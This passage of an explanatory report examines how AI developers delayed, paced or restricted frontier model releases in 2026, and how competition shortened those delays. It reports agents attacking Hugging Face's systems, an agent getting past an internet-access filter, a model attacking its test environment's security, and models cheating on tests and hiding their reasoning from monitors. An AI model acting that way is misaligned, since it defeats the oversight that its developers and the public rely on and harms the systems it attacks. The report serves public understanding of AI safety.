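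### Misuse classifiers and general release

Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model on June 9, relying on classifiers that detect misuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks about a sensitive cybersecurity topic, the system sends the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant to replace Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

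The timing was surprising because only a week earlier, on June 2, Anthropic had written that it had not built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarked on how quickly the company had moved from restricting the model to selling a public version. Perhaps the safeguards were almost finished by June 2, or perhaps Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had described. The government's export-control order three days after the launch suggests that officials were not satisfied with the safeguards.

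OpenAI spent much of Astra's delay on safeguards. It tested the model with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and later detection to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks and checked whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

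These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced all of them itself. It also designed the second test after learning what had gone wrong, so the results may be weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that staying within scope remained a problem.

OpenAI warned that, in addition to blocked security work, users could see Astra's monitors interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection with cybersecurity.

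Weak classifiers can stop a general release altogether. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had not reached the standard it thought more capable models needed. Some coverage confused this pause with the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the two.

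Shortly before this, on November 9, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company has warned that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". If so, a developer that waited for perfect classifiers would never release anything, so each developer has to decide how many failures it can accept.

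Google opened Argon more widely on October 13. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Consumers had to be paying subscribers, as Digital Trends noted in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

### Which delays did developers choose?

A late model can look like a cautious release from outside. The cases of 2026 had quite different causes:

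| Model | Delay or restriction in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos class | February to June 9 | Anthropic chose to wait for cyber safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From June 12; restrictions lifted around the beginning of July | Compulsory government order |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview from late June to July 9 | Government requests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks before September 3 | OpenAI chose to strengthen its safeguards |
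| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Due in June, never released | Google fell behind schedule |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 to October 13 | Google chose to test with partners first |

Only two of the four months that Anthropic delayed Mythos, from April 7 to June 9, were clearly a decision to withhold it. Constantin reported Amodei as saying that the company had Mythos-class models in February and limited them to a few cyber-defence partners until June, and that he thinks it lost much of its lead as a result. But those partners got access only in April, and Anthropic would have spent some of the earlier time on testing under any policy.

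OpenAI made its own decision to delay Astra, and a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. OpenAI waited because it had paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and then found that Astra might be Critical.

Google's case is the most mixed, and its delay was not a safety measure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but Google later abandoned it. *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, in The Business Times, reports that over the following months the company reorganised its DeepMind laboratory and several leaders of the Gemini project left. Mills adds that poor morale contributed to the delay.

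The two weeks of limited access to Argon were a real stage of release, and Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary process at the time. It is hard to say what those weeks achieved for safety. The internal Google results that Digital Trends relayed were about productivity, such as a rise of more than 35% in the code its AI agents submitted.

Mills suggested that the wider debate about AI safety might lead people to judge Google's extra time less harshly. If so, a developer that is merely late has a reason to present itself as careful. Anthropic and OpenAI at least published some account of what they did while they waited, which gives outsiders something to check.

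## What makes a delay responsible rather than a mere postponement?

Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro after months of delay, and safety had nothing to do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI do give safety as the reason for their delays, and outsiders need some way to judge whether they mean it. Participants and critics have suggested various tests, usually in the middle of an argument about something else:

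- The developer names the safety work it will do in the extra time. This follows from Amodei's September definition of pacing.
- The developer states what would end the delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, called for common limits on development that companies would not cross until they had reached a concrete safety milestone.
- The delay covers internal use as well as sale. Amodei wants companies to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI.
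- Outsiders can check the delay. Amodei's definition requires third-party evaluators to confirm the safety work. The Tech Trenches columnist also wants someone outside the company to be able to audit the dates.
- The delay costs the developer something. This test is a synthesis. It borrows the idea of a costly signal from the CSET paper by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, who did not propose it as a condition for delays.

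Nobody has put the five forward as a set, so the combination is a synthesis too.

A developer's sacrifices and outside checks give people a reason to believe it, but they do not make its models safer. A delay in which engineers close a serious security hole does more good than one in which they fix nothing, even if the developer sacrifices much less for it.

### Anthropic's measures of November 30

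Amodei announced or described four measures in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

| Measure | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's own judgement of its security and alignment work |
| It holds some new frontier models back from general release | Open | Better misuse classifiers |
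| It keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors | 14 days | The calendar |
| It moves technical staff to safety work | Open | Anthropic's decision |

Anthropic did well at specifying what work the delay was for. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company had already moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in all. Some of them had led capabilities work. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, began replacing outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data to improve alignment.

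It also reported fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were or how many remain.

The staff moves are probably the most convincing of the four measures. People who have left capability research for security are no longer building the next model, whereas a company can postpone a training run and do nothing useful in the meantime. More than 100 employees also know whether the company moved them.

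Anthropic was much vaguer about what would end the postponement. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Johnson reported, but he didn't say what would satisfy him. A firmer condition might be that a hired team of hackers spends a month trying to steal the weights and fails. Without such a condition, Anthropic can start in January whatever the state of its security, and nobody outside can say that it broke its word.

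The postponement also leaves much of the company's research alone, since smaller-scale development continues.

The 14-day wait mainly limits what Anthropic's own researchers may do with a new model. They may use it for safety, security and alignment as soon as the company approves it for internal use, but during the wait they may not use it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He presented it as an experiment and admitted that it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require.

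Two weeks is short, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so Anthropic loses only the extra help the new model would have given. The wait also ends on the fifteenth day whatever the safety researchers have found, unless Anthropic separately decides to hold the model longer.

Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. The Tech Trenches columnist complained that Amodei's essay mentions no one who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could address much of this by locking capability teams out of the model for two weeks and showing an evaluator the access logs.

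The hold on general release has the clearest purpose, and customers can see whether a model has gone on sale. But the hold doesn't restrict what Anthropic does with the same models internally, and it didn't stop the company from launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

### How much did six weeks cost Anthropic?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. Scripps News reports that he also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially.

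The Tech Trenches columnist argued that the products Anthropic sells this quarter arrived on schedule and that only a training run nobody can see slipped. He pointed out that Anthropic had held Mythos back for about four months with little publicity, whereas this six-week delay came with a programme of legislation. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, and he conceded that he could not tell how much the essay contributed.

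These observations are fair, but they don't show that the delay cost the company nothing. Postponing pretraining doesn't reduce a company's sales this quarter, because the model would not have been ready to sell for some time. The company loses sales later if a competitor gets a better model to customers first. Investors may also have decided that a careful company faces less risk of a disaster or a government ban, so its share price could rise even while it falls behind its competitors.

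### Can anyone outside verify the delay?

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its original schedule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called Archimedes asked whether it might be "safety-washing". The reader suggested that perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on their later training anyway.

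The news was also older than the headlines suggested. On October 26, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in it that it had put off pretraining its next base model by over a month to protect the weights from theft. This appeared among the risk factors, where a company warns investors about things that could hurt its business. Anthropic listed on November 19, and Amodei's essay followed eleven days later. The columnist complains that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as leadership on safety.

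The S-1 is also the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Even the columnist believed that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had also put the delay on record before November began, so Amodei can't have invented it afterwards to make an ordinary late start look responsible. And a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent a handicap and disclose it to buyers.

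Another LessWrong reader, Jacob Young, thought that someone inside the company would speak out if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. This is plausible, since many employees must know when a large training run starts, but one of them would have to be willing to take the risk.

Neither argument fully answers Archimedes. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic postponed a run, but it does not show what the company would otherwise have done with its computers, or whether the security work was good enough when the run began. By the columnist's account, the filing gave protecting the weights as the only reason, while Amodei's essay added alignment. To settle these questions, someone would have to see the internal schedule and the records of computer use. Embedded evaluators might do so, but Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that developers had not given them the full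 access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused twice after its agents did things they should not have done, whereas Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Anthropic does not clearly deserve more credit for this, because outsiders can learn from an incident what the developer needs to fix.

The two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. It restarted the run after tightening its monitoring and security controls and deciding for itself that they were good enough.

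The pause passes the test of internal use fairly well, because OpenAI stopped training and also stopped employees' work with Astra that did not meet the new controls.

The September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

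The length of this second pause is unclear. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, looked back on it in OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, but gave no length or end date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, which suggests that at least some of the work had restarted by then. Roger Dearnaley wrote in a LessWrong comment that OpenAI's slowdown that autumn lasted about as long as Anthropic's six weeks, but he gave no source.

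OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was its own confidence, which is no firmer a standard than Amodei's satisfaction. Altman and Brockman said the pause had a "real competitive cost", which is plausible for a company that stops training its best models while its rivals continue. They also complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Rivals can make the same complaint about OpenAI, which has not published when or why it decided to resume.

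### The gap between internal and public models

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it to build the next one, while the public still has the last one it released.

If a developer holds every model for six months before releasing it, the public can still fall further behind as the developer's research speeds up. A developer that finishes a new model every four months has, on average, one and a half finished models that the public has not seen. If those models then speed up its research so that it finishes one every two months, the average rises to three.

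Something like this speed-up may already be happening. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, it found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. These results are uncertain, and outsiders can't examine them closely because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

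Customers also have less computing power than the lab, so even with the same model they would see much less of what it can do. One Anthropic research run used 31 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) in about 36 hours. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) estimated that a customer who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time.

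The public also learns less about the dangers of a withheld model. Independent researchers can't test it freely and ordinary users can't report its faults. People outside the company then depend on what it chooses to publish or what its employees tell reporters.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, is based on more than two dozen sources. According to Parekh's summary, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some thought researchers could still fix the problems.

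The employees said that during reinforcement learning, a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat on its tests, including ways around its own safety restrictions. They added that the most advanced models seemed to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

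One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't repeat tests on models they don't have. Mills had enough sources that they were unlikely to be just a few unhappy employees, but their number is little help in judging what share of either company agrees with them. The public has some evidence of how capable the models are. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, produced with help from a Claude model that the public can't use. Mathematicians were still debating what the proof had achieved.

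If the employees are right, keeping the models internal would have the benefit of stopping criminals from renting them. It would do little about a model that deceives its monitors, since the monitors work inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also started inside OpenAI's own test environment. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed in a reply to Axios that internal use alone doesn't guarantee safety, and added that the company might accept delays that hurt its business. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

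On this evidence, a developer that only delays general release fails the test of internal use, and that failure matters more the longer it waits.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits

In their statement of November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the industry. The first is that developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

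Altman wrote in an accompanying post that the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grew, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI wants the decision for the first threshold to depend mainly on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

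Any such threshold needs a measure of capability. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations and calls it the closest thing the company has to an IQ score for models.

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, researchers look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average this over the text:

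log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. A lower score means better predictions, and a model that predicted every token with complete certainty would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of this score. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the 0.99 it reports for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

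OpenAI measured its models on company code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki matched the scores with abilities that had appeared along the way, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
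| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought. This kind of condition is better than those either company set for its own delays, because a developer would have to produce something before continuing.

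The measure has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki himself listed four, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*:

- Developers use different data for training and testing, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting tokens is not itself a task that anyone cares about.
- The score leaves out improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a tiny gain in the score could mean a large gain in intelligence.

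Leaving out later training is the most damaging of these for a safety limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. If the industry had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could have made nearly all of that progress without crossing it.

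Comparing companies is also difficult because each developer splits text into tokens differently. Smaller tokens are generally easier to predict, so a company could get a lower score per token without having a better model. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from OpenAI's method of measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of data.

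Still, several people outside OpenAI thought the figures were useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus doubted it was exactly right, but preferred it to measuring computing power alone, since researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Mowshowitz suggested that companies could start by publishing the trend for their own models, even if nobody could yet compare companies.

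That would help with the gap between internal and public models. OpenAI's graph includes an unreleased model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders now have at least one score for a model they can't use. Publishing that score gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, the kind of disadvantage that makes a signal believable.

Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one, and neither did Altman and Brockman. Pachocki expects that AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring will improve fast enough to keep up.

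## How does competition shorten a delay?

A developer that spends two extra months on safeguards gives its competitors two months to catch up. If it expects them to use the time, it has a reason to wait one month instead, or not at all. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead the developer is and how much it would mind losing.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a short mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

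The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one version of the model, every team knows how capable the others are. Call the leader's advantage over the second team d. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower has two options:

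- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- **Undercut the leader.** Because the follower is less capable by d, it can win only by setting its own safety just below s − d. It can then expect about s − d.

Undercutting pays if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. A leader that wants to stay in front therefore can't be safer than d/e. Since s can't exceed 1 either, the leader chooses

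s = min(1, d/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team, writing Δ for the lead, but they leave out the algebra.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower would undercut it, because the follower could expect almost 0.4 by undercutting and only 0.3 by waiting. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety level also halves, to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

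Both teams would prefer a race in which everyone took full precautions. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then do even better by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader would lower its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the two would keep taking turns cutting safety until the leader's level reached 0.4.

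This resembles the imagined case of Developers A and B. In the model, a leader that is safer than d/e gives the follower a reason to overtake it, so B can release because A was careful. However, B overtakes only by being less safe than A.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to about 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

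This complicates the suggestion that developers publish the perplexity scores of their unreleased models. The scores would help companies agree on a limit, but without an agreement they would show a nervous leader how small its lead was. Armstrong and colleagues noticed a similar problem with secrecy, which may make a race safer but also makes trust harder to build.

### What the racing model leaves out

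The teams in the theoretical model race only once, but real developers release AI models every few weeks and expect to meet the same competitors again. A company that takes advantage of a rival's caution in September may find that rival less cautious in November, which gives it some reason to hold back. A real developer that falls behind can also recover, while the losing team in the theoretical model never gets another chance.

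The model also leaves out customers who value safety. Its precautions only slow a team down, but a bank may pay more for an AI agent that stays within its instructions.

The example also has no regulator. Suppose a government required both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.7. The follower is behind by 0.2, so it could not legally cut safety enough to overtake a leader whose safety was 0.9 or less. Restraining the follower would therefore also let the leader be more careful, choosing 0.9 instead of 0.4.

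Armstrong and colleagues note that they left out refinements such as varying levels of enmity between teams and uncertainty about capabilities. The model also includes only one kind of failure, a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Most of the misuse that developers worried about in 2026 would be much less serious, and the harm would fall largely on people other than the developers. The model's numbers therefore can't be used to estimate the real chance of a disaster, but its main result is plausible: a developer with a small lead has less room for caution than one with a large lead.

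### The launches of September to November 2026

If competition shortens delays, its effects should be visible in the autumn of 2026, when several developers had just called for a slowdown and were also very close in ability. These were the main events:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Anthropic | Launched Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 22, within hours | OpenAI | Launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
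| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests |
| September 30 | Google | Gave Gemini 4 Argon to a few security partners |
| October 13 | Google | Opened Argon to businesses and paying consumers |
| Before November 9 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Carbon |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
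| November 18 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |
| November 19 | Anthropic | Listed its shares on Nasdaq |

The launches of September 22 came ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay, which Altman had supported. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described them as part of a price war. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI set its prices 50% below its existing promotional prices for GPT-5.6. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two companies were reducing their own ability to profit.

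Other pressures also favored a shorter delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, Anthropic and OpenAI needed returns on very large investments and faced cheap competitors, particularly Chinese ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI launched second, but it can't have built and tested two models in a few hours. At most, Anthropic's announcement affected the hour OpenAI chose to launch.

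It is also unclear whether either company cut its safety work short. Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment testing so far, and it applied safeguards it had previously reserved for Fable. The model often suspected it was being evaluated, which weakened the tests, but this has no obvious connection with haste. Nolan also noted that the new models were cheaper rather than much more capable. Selling such models is consistent with asking the industry to slow down at the frontier.

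Google's releases look more like a race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google was already months late with a major model it had promised for June, so it would have wanted to release Argon as soon as it could, whatever OpenAI did. That makes it hard to tell whether Google saw an opening in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though Argon reached its first partners within days of that decision.

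Anthropic launched its new Claude Fable and Mythos models on November 9, after Argon and Carbon and ten days before its own stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* called the launch a "resounding response" to Google. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Carbon at 61.2%, although Carbon stayed ahead on a test of business tasks. The timing was convenient for a company about to sell shares. But "response" was the newspaper's word, and Anthropic had let outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, test the models before launch.

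Launches were so frequent that some were bound to fall close together. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from large American developers in September, and cited a Nikkei count of 16 from ten Chinese companies. If the American launches had fallen on random days, each would have had between a one-in-four and a one-in-three chance of sharing its day with another. The chance of two separate companies launching on the same day was lower, because the count includes variants that one company launched together. Still, two launches on the same day are weak evidence that one caused the other, and launches a week apart are even weaker evidence.

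None of the coverage of these launches quotes a developer saying it released a model because a rival was holding one back. An executive may still have had that motive, but a company would probably rather talk about lower prices and better coding than admit it was taking advantage of a competitor's caution.

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 is a better-documented case of competitive pressure, because insiders described the motive to reporters. But OpenAI's leaders feared that rivals would release first. A developer may hurry because of that fear or because a rival's delay gives it an opportunity, but only in the second case is it reacting to the rival's restraint.

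OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain with the racing model. Although the company had close competitors, it gave up a planned October launch and had no successor on sale until November 17. Perhaps it cared more about safety than the model assumes. It may also have feared what customers, courts and the government would do if another of its agents misbehaved so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Armstrong and colleagues left out these outside pressures, which may have outweighed the disadvantage of waiting in this case.

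### What did holding Mythos back cost?

Amodei has roughly estimated how much of its lead Anthropic lost by delaying one release. In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's talk of safety. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, and Mowshowitz reproduced the whole reply on his blog, thezvi. Amodei wrote that releasing the Mythos-class models to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that by waiting until June Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said the delay had let many companies secure their systems before models with strong hacking skills became widely available.

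He gave no figure in dollars or months and did not explain how he reached the estimate. He was also defending his company at the time. Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

One such consideration could be the risk of government intervention. When Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in June, officials forced it offline within three days. An earlier release with weaker safeguards might have ended the same way, in which case Anthropic gave up less by waiting than Amodei's comparison suggests.

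The d in the racing model is a lead in capability, which Anthropic may not have lost, since it could keep using Mythos internally. But it clearly gave up time as the only seller of such a model, and with it some revenue, some customers and the chance to see how millions of people would use it. Because revenue pays for computers, a long enough loss of sales would eventually reduce the capability lead too.

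If a careful developer loses some of its lead, it has less room for caution in the next race. In the worked example, a leader that loses half its lead can maintain only half as much safety in the following race. Amodei made a similar point in September, when he wrote that the size of the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down.

In his reply, Amodei also gave a more direct example of competitive pressure than the launch dates provide. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many harmless questions, enough that biologists joke about them. He said some competitors try to win customers from Anthropic by advertising how permissive their own models are with biology. If that is accurate, those companies are using weaker safeguards as a selling point, and Anthropic loses customers as long as it keeps its filters strict.

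### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also push developers towards caution. He calls this the "race to the top", and Anthropic has used it to justify building frontier models since the company began.

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes several ways one company's safety work can affect the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so competitors copy them. Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders supervise the whole industry. Amodei stresses that this does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

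Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it. He says the same happens, though less often, with customers and the media.

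Suppose, in the racing model, that employees and customers reward safety enough to offset half of the speed lost to it. A team's score is then c − 0.5s, and the follower has to cut its safety by 0.4, instead of 0.2, to make up the same lead. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues did not include this case, but it follows from their method. If the rewards offset all of the lost speed, no team would gain by giving up safety.

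Some events in 2026 fit Amodei's account. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI then made the same promise. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. By the end of September, OpenAI had done much the same with Astra's cyber capabilities, and Google had with Argon.

However, the same standard of evidence should apply here as to the launches. OpenAI and Google may have copied Anthropic, or they may have been reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and the government's new testing scheme. Google also opened Argon more widely after only 13 days, while Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models with its partners for about nine weeks. Google may have had better safeguards ready by then, but if Anthropic started a race to the top, its rivals did not match the length of its restriction.

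An earlier delay by Anthropic had even less visible effect, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure about the safety of such a new technology.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise its competitors' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

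Mowshowitz thinks this concession weakens the case for leading, because a company does not need to be first if it can set an example from second place. In his response to the essay, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws other companies into both races. That might be worthwhile if Anthropic's standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers them "woefully inadequate".

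Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but sees a flaw in it. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who share its culture, so they may praise a safety practice to fit in. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice mattered to candidates. He concedes that the effects are usually good, since companies would still be adopting sound practices, even if for a mistaken reason.

Calvin criticized Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's footnote. By thezvi's account, Amodei agreed that this was among several things Anthropic could have handled better. Calvin also criticized its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they came before his call for pacing.

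Mowshowitz's objection applies most strongly to delays. A rival loses very little by copying a risk report or a new training technique, but if it copies a four-month delay, it loses four months of sales. Recruits and customers would have to value patience highly to make up for that, and Amodei's own estimate of what Mythos cost suggests that in this case they did not.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

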